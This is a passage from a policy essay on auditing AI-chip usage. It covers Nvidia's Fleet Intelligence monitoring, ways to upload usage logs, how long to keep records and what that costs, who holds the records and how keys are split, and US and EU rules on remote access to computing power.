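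Nvidia's *Release Notes* also describe a form of heartbeat, in which the agent signals that it is running and the customer can see when each machine was last online. An optional feature removes machines that have been offline for a set time and keeps a list of the removals. The notes also list software faults that an auditor would have to allow for. In one, a single undetected chip stopped the agent from sending its initial information about the whole machine. In another, the service displayed duplicate serial numbers for some GB200 chips.

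The chips keep running during a network failure. However, each transmission covers only the latest minute by default, so a longer outage would probably leave a gap in Nvidia's copy, even though the machine keeps the data for a day. An audit system would need to send the missing data when the connection returned.

The service estimates a chip's location from the delay in communication between the chip and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the accuracy is similar to locating a computer by its internet address. That is usually enough to identify a country, but not a building.

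On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool is meant to let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites in person. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report of a narrower requirement for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status.

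Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, about the size of the example fleet. If each machine has eight chips and uses the default schedule, that is about 18 million transmissions a day. Ordinary software can therefore already handle regular reporting from a fleet of this size.

Fleet Intelligence verifies identity, location and health, but Nvidia's list of the data it collects includes no running total of operations and no weight snapshots. If the operator of the example fleet used the tool, it would show that 12,900 chips were heavily used for 90 days. An auditor could roughly estimate the FLOP from the tensor-core activity, but couldn't tell whether the run was permitted.

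The chip signs its firmware measurements, but the utilisation figures pass through the host, where the operator can forge them. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, one command stops the agent and another removes its credentials, and the agent then sends nothing. Nvidia can offer customers a digitally signed inventory report, but the signature can't correct false data from the host.

A different tool comes closer to recording what the chips are used for. Nvidia's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) describes Google software that lists AI jobs on Kubernetes, a common system for managing work on servers, along with details such as the model and software package. The software covers only recognised types of job in the parts of the system that the operator has opted in, so an operator could hide a job by running it elsewhere.

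### The dispute over remote reporting

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. It gave the same assurance when it presented its monitoring software, writing that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

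This is a reasonable reply for Fleet Intelligence, because the customer installs the agent, can read its code and can stop it without affecting the chips. But the same features make the tool weak against an operator who wants to cheat. The reply also depended on the service being optional, and it will be mandatory for neoclouds outside the US.

That defence doesn't work for acknowledged upload, because the chip is designed to stop when no receipt arrives. Publishing the firmware would show that it contained no hidden functions, but an operator in China would still depend on a server that someone else could turn off. Hash-first upload is easier to defend because the firmware only has to send short messages in a known format and needs no function that lets an outside server stop the chip.

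The distrust is mutual. Shavit considers the possibility that a chipmaker and an operator secretly cooperate on firmware that disables the log. Each side therefore has a reason to inspect the firmware, whichever country made the chip.

The semiconductor industry has opposed the Chip Security Act, a US bill on detecting the diversion of exported chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's November announcement is a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls. A company that requires remote checks of its own customers would find it hard to argue that such checks are impractical, although it may still object to a government setting the terms.

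The extra work for sellers seems a weaker objection to Fleet Intelligence itself. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia. Rudometkin complained that new US export rules add more time-consuming compliance work for honest customers, but said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. This is one seller's view of a free program that does not interfere with the chips. A firmware log that could interrupt a training run would cost customers more.

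### Remote monitoring in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has used remote transmission for many years. At some sites, its cameras, electronic seals and radiation detectors store data locally and also send protected copies to the agency, but inspectors still visit. Gomes cites this combination of continuous monitoring and physical inspection to support periodic check-ins for chips at sites without a permanent connection.

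The IAEA's instruments only observe, and a reactor keeps running if their connection is lost, so the arrangement is closer to batched upload than to acknowledged upload. The agency also installs its own instruments, whereas AI usage records would come from chips owned by the company being monitored.

Remote monitoring depends on the host country's cooperation. In February 2021, Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to some surveillance recordings. The cameras kept running, but the recordings stayed in Iran. Hash-first upload would have the same weakness, because the host country could still refuse to hand over the records, even though the hashes would reveal any changes to them.

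### Which design suits which operator

Batches with heartbeats are the sensible default for a commercial cloud company with good network connections. The company already sends similar data to suppliers and customers, and it can't risk a faulty server stopping its chips. If its customers object to a detailed record of their usage, it can send hashes of the meter readings and keep the readings itself.

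A developer of frontier models has more to lose from a leak, so it should use hash-first upload with heartbeats. If the example fleet belonged to such a developer, the developer could send each snapshot hash immediately, a hash of the fleet's meter readings once a day and a heartbeat every hour. After seven days without contact, the auditor could send an inspector instead of restricting the chips. The chips should also keep their own copies of the records, so that the inspector can compare them with the server's.

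Military and other isolated sites need collection at inspection, preferably with a second copy of the log in the server's management controller. Fleet Intelligence can write its data to files where there is no network, and a courier could carry similar files out between inspections. Some sites might accept a one-way link, which lets data leave but physically prevents it from entering. It could carry hashes and simple heartbeats, but no receipts or random numbers could come back, so the auditor would have less proof that a heartbeat was new.

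For rival states that accept a connection, hash-first upload combined with inspections is the most plausible arrangement. It gives the other side early evidence without giving it the models or control over the chips. A state that refuses any connection can have its records collected at inspections instead, but the inspections would need to be more frequent.

Acknowledged upload suits operators that the auditor can already legally order to shut down, such as a domestic company licensed for very large training runs or one that has already broken the rules. Even then, the chips should keep running for a grace period after an upload goes unacknowledged, so that a brief network fault doesn't stop 100,000 chips.

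## Setting how long each record is kept

The retention period is the time for which someone must keep a record. It should cover the slowest case that the auditor still wants to be able to prove. In that case, the record dates from the first day of a long forbidden run, and the next inspection misses the run. Suspicion arises only later, perhaps through a whistleblower or a leaked model, and then the two sides argue over the evidence. The period is the sum of these times:

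retention period = longest run + wait for the next inspection + delay before suspicion + time to settle a dispute

For the example fleet, a regulator might allow 12 months for the run, 1 month for the wait, 24 months for suspicion to arise and 12 months for the dispute, a total of 49 months.

The one-month wait matches the worked example in Shavit, which has a monitoring period (the time between rounds of inspections) of 30 days. That example aims for a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run, so up to one run in ten would have to be discovered some other way.

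The 24-month delay before suspicion makes up almost half of the total. Doubling it would add two years to the retention period, while inspecting every two months instead of every month would add only one month. The delay is also the least certain of the four numbers. It is a guess, because nobody has operated such an inspection system and there are no statistics on how late violations surface.

The 12 months for the run are needed only if the retention period starts when the chip makes the record. If it starts when the run ends, 37 months are enough. Similarly, under US export rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 762* starts the period at the latest of several events, including the export, any known diversion of the goods and the end of the transaction.

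The retention period for a training transcript can start when the run ends, because the operator knows when that is. The chip's firmware doesn't have this information, so its records need to be kept for the full 49 months. A transcript's retention period should restart if the operator resumes training the same model. Otherwise, an operator could train half of a forbidden model, wait for the transcript to expire, and then finish training it.

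### Periods for each type of record

Keeping everything for 49 months would be simple but expensive, and most of the expense would come from the memory copies. A more practical schedule is:

| Record | Period |
|---|---|
| Entries on the chip | Until the archive confirms receipt |
| Hashes and daily totals | At least 49 months, preferably ten years |
| Hourly meter readings | 13 months, then daily totals only |
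| Memory copies | 13 months, then a random 1 in 100 until month 49 |
| Training transcripts | Until checked, or 37 months after the run ends |

The chip may overwrite an entry once the archive has returned a signed receipt for it. The chip must therefore be able to store entries for longer than any likely interruption in deliveries to the archive or, if it has no network connection, longer than the wait for the inspector.

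Hourly readings take little space, but they are commercially sensitive, and daily totals are enough for compute accounting. Before the operator deletes the readings, the auditor should add them up and compare the result with the chip's own total.

Keeping records until an auditor has checked them works for chips in the inspection sample. Auditors may never select most of the other chips, so the records of those chips need a fixed end date. For memory copies, the first two parts of the formula set that date at 13 months, by which time the longest run has ended and the next round of inspections has taken place.

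A hash loses most of its value to the auditor once the memory copy it was made from is deleted. Rerunning the training can't replace the copy, because even slight hardware noise leads to a completely different hash. The remaining hash is evidence only that the chip copied its memory at a certain time.

Keeping a random 1 percent of the copies solves much of this problem. The forbidden run produces about 116,000 snapshots, so around 1,160 copies would survive until month 49, and the auditor needs only a few. The auditor must choose which copies to keep, at random, after the hashes are in the archive, and the operator must keep every copy until then. Otherwise the operator could discard the other copies early if it knew the selection in advance, or keep only harmless copies if it made the selection itself.

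Transcripts need more care because small jobs need them too. Shavit requires a transcript for every training run on a sampled chip, since without one an auditor can't tell whether a slice of weights came from a small run or a large one. Once the auditor has checked a transcript, a signed finding and the transcript's hash can replace it.

Replaying a transcript also requires compatible hardware. Shavit warns that maintaining compatible clusters may be quite challenging, and it becomes harder as chips leave the market. The export rules similarly require a company to supply, on request, the equipment and, if necessary, the staff to read ordinary records. An operator who keeps transcripts for three years would have to keep some of the old chips too.

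### The size and cost of the archive

The example fleet's 10,000 snapshots a day, at up to 80 GB each, would come to 800 TB a day.

Large cloud companies have in recent years charged roughly $20 per terabyte per month for storage that customers can read immediately, and roughly $1 for deep archives that take hours to retrieve. At those round prices, and leaving out retrieval fees, the yearly cost once the archive has filled up would be:

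| Contents | Volume | At $20 | At $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All memory copies for 49 months | 1.19 million TB | $286 million | $14 million |
| All memory copies for 13 months | 317,000 TB | $76 million | $3.8 million |
| 1 percent of copies for 36 more months | 8,800 TB | $2.1 million | $105,000 |
| Hourly readings for 49 months | 0.46 TB | $110 | $5.50 |
| Snapshot hashes for 49 months | 0.002 TB | Under $1 | A few cents |

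If the fleet's chips rent for $2 an hour, a year's rental is worth about $1.75 billion. Keeping every copy in readily accessible storage would add 16 percent to that for 49 months of records, or 4 percent for 13 months. Shavit argues that operators would accept a 1 percent overhead much more easily than a 20 percent one. Deep archives would bring the added cost below 1 percent for either period. Retrieving records from them would take some hours, which hardly matters when the operator has two weeks to answer a request.

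These figures are upper limits because they count the chip's entire 80 GB of memory, while Shavit's firmware copies only the weights. In a common training method, each weight takes 2 bytes, and its gradient and optimizer values take about 14 more. The weights would then fill at most 10 GB, and 13 months of copies would cost about $9.5 million a year in readily accessible storage. Chips that serve a finished model hold slices of the same unchanging weights, so the operator can store each slice once.

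The size of a transcript depends mainly on how often the operator saves an intermediate copy of the model. For a model with a trillion weights, each copy takes about 14 TB, including the optimizer values that a replay needs. Daily copies over the 90-day run would take 1,260 TB, and hourly copies about 30,000 TB.

Saving copies less often reduces the storage that transcripts need, but each check then takes longer and uses more chip time, because the auditor has to repeat all the training between two copies. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would take about 13 hours to repeat one hour of work by 12,900 chips, and about 13 days to repeat a day of it.

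### Retention periods in current law

No current law sets a retention period for chip usage records, but lawmakers have had to choose one for similar evidence.

US export rules require companies to keep records for five years. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Five-Year Records Retention Requirement for Export Transactions and Boycott Actions* (2026), the period matches the statute of limitations (the deadline for bringing a case) and preserves evidence for investigations. The rules already cover sales of AI chips. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened a route for selling Nvidia H200 chips to China, includes the five-year requirement in the paperwork that applies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarises a later rule on remote access to data centers,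 which amends the same regulations.

US sanctions law also used to require records to be kept for five years. In April 2024, Congress extended the limitation period for sanctions violations to ten years, and the Treasury extended the record-keeping period to match, starting in March 2025 (Office of Foreign Assets Control, *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations*, 2025). If a law on AI training gave prosecutors five or ten years to bring a case, that deadline would be a better basis for the retention period than a guess about when suspicion might arise.

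The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The logs are meant for tracing how a system works, spotting risks and monitoring it after sale, according to the Act's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024). *Article 18* sets a much longer period for technical documentation, which providers must keep available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

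Neither duty applies yet. An amending regulation on EUR-Lex postponed both to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, because technical standards were late. The amendment did not change the two periods, but the European Commission may limit the duties for certain products that other EU law already covers.

New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that developers may redact the safety documents they publish but must keep the unredacted information for five years. This is probably meant to let officials see later what a developer left out. An earlier version, described by the National Law Review,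 required developers to keep unredacted copies for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. That rule would have preserved the evidence for a model that stayed in use for a long time.

Truck tachographs, which record driving and rest times, are the closest match to a chip log because they also have limited memory. EU rules require haulage companies to download data from the driver's card at least every 28 days and from the vehicle unit at least every 90 days. Companies must keep the data for at least 12 months so inspectors can check working hours at the company's premises as well as at the roadside.

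In the example, suspicion arises 24 months after the inspection on day 120, when the record from day 41 is almost 27 months old. The legal periods would have these results:

| Period | Main purpose | Would the record still exist? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act logs, 6 months | Tracing faults and risks | No |
| Tachograph data, 12 months | Routine inspection | No |
| US export records, 5 years | Prosecution within the limitation period | Yes |
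| RAISE Act, 5 years | Probably later review of redactions | Yes |
| US sanctions records, 10 years | Prosecution within the limitation period | Yes |
| EU AI Act documentation, 10 years | Supervision of products on the market | Yes |

The shorter periods are minimums, so a careful company might still have the record. But both periods suit problems found in normal operation or at regular inspections. A rule against secret training also has to allow for violations found much later.

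### Short periods or long ones

The strongest reason to delete memory copies early is that they could be stolen. A legitimate training run the same size as the forbidden one would also produce about 1,290 copies a day. If the model were divided into 64 slices, one day's copies would include each slice about 20 times, at slightly different points in training. A thief with the copies from the last day of training might be able to assemble a nearly finished model. Encryption reduces this risk, but the operator must then protect the keys for as long as it keeps the copies.

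Lawsuits are another risk. In 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order remained in force for several months. Copyright holders would also want to see the training data in a transcript, so an operator who had to keep transcripts for the auditor would be keeping evidence that others could use to sue it.

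Data-protection law can also limit the period, since training data often include personal information. The EU generally requires companies to delete such information once they no longer need it for its stated purpose. The EU AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs but allows data-protection law to override it.

Two legal systems can also require conflicting retention periods. When the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control extended its retention period to ten years, a commenter pointed out that an EU directive requires financial firms to delete transaction records after five. The office acknowledged the tension but kept the ten years, saying that it already considers conflicts of law when it assesses apparent violations. An operator with data centers in both the US and the EU would want clearer guidance before it has to decide whether to delete its first transcripts.

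Another commenter asked for more time to acquire storage. The agency refused because firms had already had six months' notice. Six months is a reasonable time to add storage for financial records, but an operator of AI chips might struggle to add 317,000 TB in that time.

The argument for keeping records a long time is that violations may be discovered late. An operator who knows the deletion date can hide a forbidden model until then and use it once the records can no longer expose the violation. But an AI model hidden for four years is likely to be far behind its competitors, so a ten-year period is less useful for memory copies than for sanctions records.

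Hashes and totals carry little of this risk and cost almost nothing to store, so keeping them for ten years is reasonable. Even without the memory copies, they would show how many chips were working in a given month and whether the operator's later account matched its earlier one. Memory copies and transcripts are worth stealing, so the operator should delete them as soon as the schedule allows.

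### Deleting records in stages

The schedule leads to a series of deletions:

1. When the archive returns its receipt, the chip may overwrite the entry.
2. After 13 months, the auditor selects 1 percent of the memory copies. The operator deletes the rest and reduces the hourly readings to daily totals.
3. After 49 months, the operator deletes the selected copies. It deletes any unchecked transcript 37 months after the run ended.
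4. After ten years, the archive deletes the hashes and totals, even if the operator scrapped the chip long before.

Each deletion should leave a signed entry that records what the operator deleted, when, and under which rule. Otherwise, an auditor who finds nothing in month 30 can't distinguish a scheduled deletion from a missing log. The US export rules set a useful standard. They require an electronic archive to preserve the original record and note every change, including who made it and when, in a form that nobody can alter.

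Deleted records can survive in old backups. If the operator encrypts each month's backups with a separate key, destroying that key makes them all unreadable. A 30-day delay between scheduling a deletion and destroying the key would leave time to correct mistakes or stop the deletion.

Once an inquiry opens, the company must stop scheduled deletion of the relevant records. Under *Part 762*, if the Bureau of Industry and Security or another government agency asks for a record, even informally, the company may not destroy it without the agency's written permission. This applies even if the five-year retention period has passed.

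For the example fleet, suppose a former employee reports the forbidden run on day 200. All the memory copies still exist. If the auditor can name the 12,900 chips, the suspension covers at most 9,300 TB and costs up to $186,000 a month at the higher storage price. If the auditor knows only the dates, the suspension covers 90 days of copies from the whole fleet, or 72,000 TB, and costs $1.44 million a month.

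A narrow request to suspend deletion costs less than a broad one, but it reveals to the operator which chips the auditor suspects. The auditor could hide this by including some unrelated chips. Every suspension should have a regular review, perhaps every six months, so that a forgotten inquiry doesn't lead to permanent storage. The auditor should copy the on-chip entries at once, because the firmware will keep overwriting them.

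Reliably suspending deletion before a dispute begins could replace the last 12 months of the formula, which would cut the retention period from 49 months to 37. This is probably safe within one country, where a court can punish a company for destroying evidence, but between states the extra year is worth keeping.

### Keeping old signatures verifiable

A signature proves which chip made a record only while nobody can forge it. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge the elliptic-curve signatures in common use. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST proposed disallowing these signatures after 2035, but a record made in December 2026 with a ten-year retention period must be kept until December 2036. Once forgery is possible, an operator could create a new record, date it 2026 and sign it in the name of any chip.

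An archive can guard against forged signatures by proving that a record existed before forgery became possible. A timestamp service signs the record's hash and the date, using a stronger method than the original signature. Before that method becomes weak, the archive gets a new timestamp that covers the old one. The archive must also keep the chip's certificate and the list of keys known to be stolen at the time, because a future auditor will need both to check the original signature.

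The archive can cover a whole day's records with one timestamp. It hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, which it timestamps. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The example fleet produces about 2.4 million hourly readings and snapshot records a day, which takes 22 rounds of pairing. To prove that a particular record was included, the archive supplies 22 other hashes, or 704 bytes.

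If the hash function becomes weak, the archive has to hash the original data again with a new function, because a new timestamp alone isn't enough. The original data must therefore still exist. For the surviving memory copies, the auditor should supervise the rehashing to make sure the operator doesn't substitute different weights.

Timestamps also help with chips whose signature method is fixed at manufacture. The archive can add a newer signature as soon as a record arrives, so the chip's method has to remain secure only until then. If an inspector collects the records instead, the inspector adds the newer signature, and the chip's method has to remain secure until the visit.

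New chips could use post-quantum signatures, which should resist quantum computers but are much larger than 64-byte elliptic-curve signatures. Signatures are 2,420 to 4,627 bytes long under NIST's ML-DSA standard and 7,856 to 49,856 bytes long under its SLH-DSA standard.

With the smallest ML-DSA signature, a usage record would grow from 128 bytes to 2,484. The archive could easily hold the larger records, since 49 months of signed readings and snapshot hashes for the fleet would take about 9 TB. But a 64 KB log on the chip would hold 26 records instead of 512, and hourly readings would fill it in just over a day.

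The firmware can avoid this by signing only the latest link of the hash chain instead of each entry. An entry without its own signature takes 64 bytes, so the same 64 KB log can hold nearly 1,000 entries.

The archive can use much larger signatures because it needs only one timestamp a day. It could sign each timestamp with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which are based on different mathematics, so that a breakthrough against one would not break the other. Even at the largest signature sizes, storing both signatures for 49 months would take about 81 MB.

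## Deciding who holds the records and who may read them

Hashes and daily totals may stay in the archive for ten years, and somebody has to run it for all that time. The choice of holder is easier if four powers over a record are kept apart:

- **Storing** a record means keeping a copy and returning it unchanged.
- **Decrypting** it means having the key that makes it readable.
- **Demanding** it means being able to make someone else hand it over.
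- **Acting** on it means using it to fine the operator, refuse a licence or stop the chips.

One organisation can have all four powers, but it doesn't need to. A storage company can keep encrypted records that it can't read. IAEA inspectors review camera footage from nuclear sites but can't punish anyone. They report to the agency's board, which can refer a country to the UN Security Council. But under acknowledged upload, whoever stores the records can also stop the chips.

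The type of record also affects who may hold it. An operator might let a foreign archive keep its hashes, which reveal almost nothing, but never its memory copies.

### Six possible holders

| Holder | What it could hide | What it could leak or misuse | Who would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Any record that nobody else can check | Nothing it doesn't already know | Its customers |
| Chipmaker | A violation by a large customer | Customers' usage data; its power to certify false keys | Its own government, but not a rival state |
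| Cloud landlord | A violation by a paying tenant | Tenants' usage data, especially if it also builds models | Tenants, up to a point |
| National regulator | Violations by favoured companies or by the state itself | Trade secrets, through hackers or to help domestic companies | Domestic courts, but few foreign operators |
| International body | Violations by a powerful member state | Secrets, through staff who spy for their governments | Rival states, if both have a say in running it |
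| Independent custodian | Violations by the client that pays it | Anything it can decrypt | Both sides, if neither can dismiss it alone |

Leaving the contents with the operator creates no new leak, but it works only if someone else has the hashes.

Nvidia's monitoring service shows that a chipmaker could run the archive, but chipmakers also certify the signing keys. A dishonest chipmaker could certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist and use it to sign a false history. If someone else ran the archive, the chipmaker would have to send each false record when a real one would have been due, because it couldn't insert them years later.

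A cloud landlord owns the chips or the building and rents them to the operator. Its bills and electricity meters give the auditor a second record of how heavily the chips were used. It is a poor choice to hold more revealing records, because landlords such as Google and Microsoft also train their own models and may compete with the operator.

Governments and international bodies have lost or abused sensitive information before. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft traced to China read the email of the US Commerce Secretary, whose department includes the Bureau of Industry and Security. US newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

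Private custodians can fail in other ways. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, destroyed Enron documents in 2001 as an investigation approached. A custodian of chip records should draw its fee from a fund the operator can't withdraw, and keep only encrypted records.

### Two copies and divided keys

A second copy in a different archive protects against accidents and deliberate deletion. If one archive lost one in a thousand of the example fleet's 2.4 million daily records, it would lose 2,400 a day. If two archives each lost records at that rate through unrelated faults, only two or three records a day would be missing from both. The archives should use different software and different cloud companies, because otherwise one fault could damage both.

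Each copy is also another target for thieves, so the archives should hold encrypted records and others should hold the key. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir described in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), divides a key so that several holders must cooperate to use it.

Suppose the key is the number 42, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Pick a random slope, such as 15, and draw the line:

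y = 42 + 15x

The holders receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 57, 72 and 87. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find the key at x = 0. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can reach any value at x = 0. Real systems use much larger numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime, so nobody can infer anything about the key from the size of a share.

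If a key is split between two holders and using it takes both shares, either holder can block its use, and an operator under suspicion could claim to have lost its share. Shares also go missing by accident. If each holder has a 5 percent chance of losing its share in ten years, the key has a 9.8 percent chance of becoming unusable. If the key is split among three holders and any two shares are enough, the chance is 0.7 percent.

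In a domestic system, the three holders could be the operator, the regulator and a custodian. The regulator could then read records without the operator's consent, but only if the custodian agreed that the demand was lawful. Two rival states could each take a share and give the third to an international body.

Encrypting the records with a separate key for each chip and month limits what an audit exposes, whereas a single key would expose the whole archive at the first audit. For the example fleet, 49 months of records need 4.9 million keys, which take up only 157 MB. An audit of 500 chips over three months would use 1,500 of those keys. The chip's firmware should do the encrypting, because an operator could encrypt nonsense and nobody would notice until an audit.

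Divided control of this kind already protects the internet's master signing key for domain names. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, needs at least three of seven outside volunteers to activate the device containing the key.

For memory copies and transcripts, which should stay with the operator, hash-first upload divides the power instead, because the auditor holds the hashes.

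### A log of every reading

Each time someone opens a record, the system should log who opened it, when, and on what authority. The key holders can enforce this by refusing to use their shares of the key until the entry appears in a log that the operator can see. The operator could then tell if someone auditing 500 chips had opened the records of all 100,000 in the fleet.

A secret investigation needs an exception. The log could show a hash of the entry immediately and the entry itself after 90 days. This would let the investigator delay disclosure but not avoid it.

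Web browsers enforce a similar rule. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new website certificates from public issuers unless each comes with proof that public logs have accepted it.

The log can't show what a reader did with a record after decrypting it, so it is safer for the reader to work on the custodian's computer and take away only an answer, such as the number of chip-days in March.

With these tools, the four powers over the example fleet's readings could go to different organisations. A custodian would store them, and any two of the three key holders could decrypt them. The auditor could demand them for chips in the inspection sample, and only the regulator could act on the findings, subject to appeal in court.

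### A cluster that both sides trust

To judge the snapshot from day 41, someone has to process the memory copy and the training transcript. Shavit proposes doing this on a cluster of chips that the operator and the auditor both trust, so that the auditor learns the result without seeing the contents. In practice, a check could work like this:

1. The operator loads the memory copy and the transcript onto the cluster.
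2. The cluster hashes the memory copy, and the auditor compares the result with the hash from the chip.
3. The cluster runs the replay test on parts of the transcript that the auditor picks at random.
4. An agreed program calculates whatever the rule depends on, such as the size of the run or the finished model's test scores.
5. The cluster releases the results, and both sides watch the operator erase or destroy the disks.

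The operator needs to be sure that nothing else leaves the building, so the cluster should have no outside connection and the operator's guards should search everyone who leaves. The auditor needs to be sure that nobody has falsified the results. It could choose the chips at random from a larger batch, inspect them and seal the machines. Both sides would have to approve the software.

Limiting the size of the results protects the operator's model even from a malicious test program. If each of 100 checks returns one 64-bit number, the auditor receives 800 bytes, while a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 TB. The program could leak a few training settings in 800 bytes, but not the model. The auditor could therefore keep some of its tests secret, so that the operator can't prepare for them.

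Between 1996 and 2002, the US, Russia and the IAEA developed a similar approach for weapons inspections. Their equipment measured plutonium from warheads but displayed only a green or red light, to keep the weapon's design secret. They demonstrated prototypes but never put the system into use. The host country may worry that such a device secretly stores data, and the inspectors may worry that a hidden switch turns the light green. AI chips would raise the same suspicions, particularly if one side's companies had designed them.

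A failed check also gives the auditor little evidence to show anyone else. Before a regulator acts on the failure, a few experts acceptable to both sides could examine the contents inside the cluster.

### The US rule on remote access

Existing law gives governments some power to demand records, mostly about sales and customers. The newest example is a US interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, on renting computing power to Chinese companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. They wanted to stop companies from avoiding limits on chip shipments by using data centers in third countries.

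This partly reverses an old position. In 2009 and again in 2014, the bureau advised that providing cloud computing capacity fell outside the export rules, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains.

The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the fastest H100:

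989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

For the slower PCIe version of the H100, the threshold is about 990 chips. The example fleet has roughly 130 times the threshold number of chips, and its forbidden run uses 17 times the threshold number. A customer with only 760 H100s would need more than four years to finish that run.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the threshold also applies across linked data centers, which share work and data as a single system, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several sites. The rule also covers a change of use after the chips arrive, even if their current owner had no part in the original sale. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Recommendation systems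 used by online shops and social networks are exempt.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mainly sets duties concerning customers and deliveries. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It waives the licence for companies with US headquarters or a US parent if certain reports are made. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips makes these reports. Neither duty requires a log of what the chips computed or regular audits of such a log.

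A usage log would still be useful evidence, because a contract for 700 chips doesn't prove that the customer never had 900. Hourly readings labelled by customer would show the highest number in use at once. They would miss chips that the customer rented but left idle, which also count because the threshold measures the capacity available to the customer.

The bureau could ask for such logs as a condition of a licence. Under its record-keeping rules, Part 762, people outside the US must already produce the records that the export rules or a licence require them to keep. Without such a condition, the bureau would have to argue that a usage log is a record of a controlled transaction, which an operator could dispute.

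The definition of knowledge could discourage operators from keeping logs voluntarily, because a log might prove that they knew a customer had crossed the threshold. US export rules partly counter this by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as evidence of knowledge.

### Other powers to audit

Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence to support Bureau of Industry and Security audits. It would help an official confirm where a chip is, but not what it has computed. Nvidia is also applying the remote access rule worldwide and supports a law that would give the rule explicit statutory authority, making it harder to challenge in court.

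On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors will have access to usage records only if the standards or their contracts provide for it.

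Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer of general-purpose models to supply documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The documentation includes the computing power used in training. The Commission could probably obtain chip records to check that figure, but only if someone had kept them.

### A Singaporean operator in Malaysia

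Suppose a Singaporean company runs 5,000 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, and rents 2,000 of them to a customer registered in Japan. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspects that the customer's ultimate parent is Chinese. Together, the 2,000 chips come to about 2.6 times the threshold, so the rental would need a licence if the parent is Chinese.

The Japanese registration wouldn't protect the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already explained in guidance from 31 May that its licence requirement for chip purchases depends on the buyer's ultimate parent, wherever the buyer is located.

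Several governments could try to obtain the log:

| Government | Source of its power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US | Licence conditions and control over future chip supplies | Can't search a building in Malaysia without Malaysian consent |
| Malaysia | The chips and the data center are on its territory | May have no law requiring the log to exist |
| Singapore | The operator's managers and offices are there | Needs a suspected offence or another ground under its own law |
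| Japan | The customer is registered there | The customer may not have the operator's log |

The US has the most leverage. The operator isn't American, so new deliveries to Johor need a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could make access to the log a condition of the licence. Chips that arrived without a licence before the rule carry no such condition, so for those the bureau would have to rely on the provisions about changes of use and on the threat of refusing future supplies. The bureau also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

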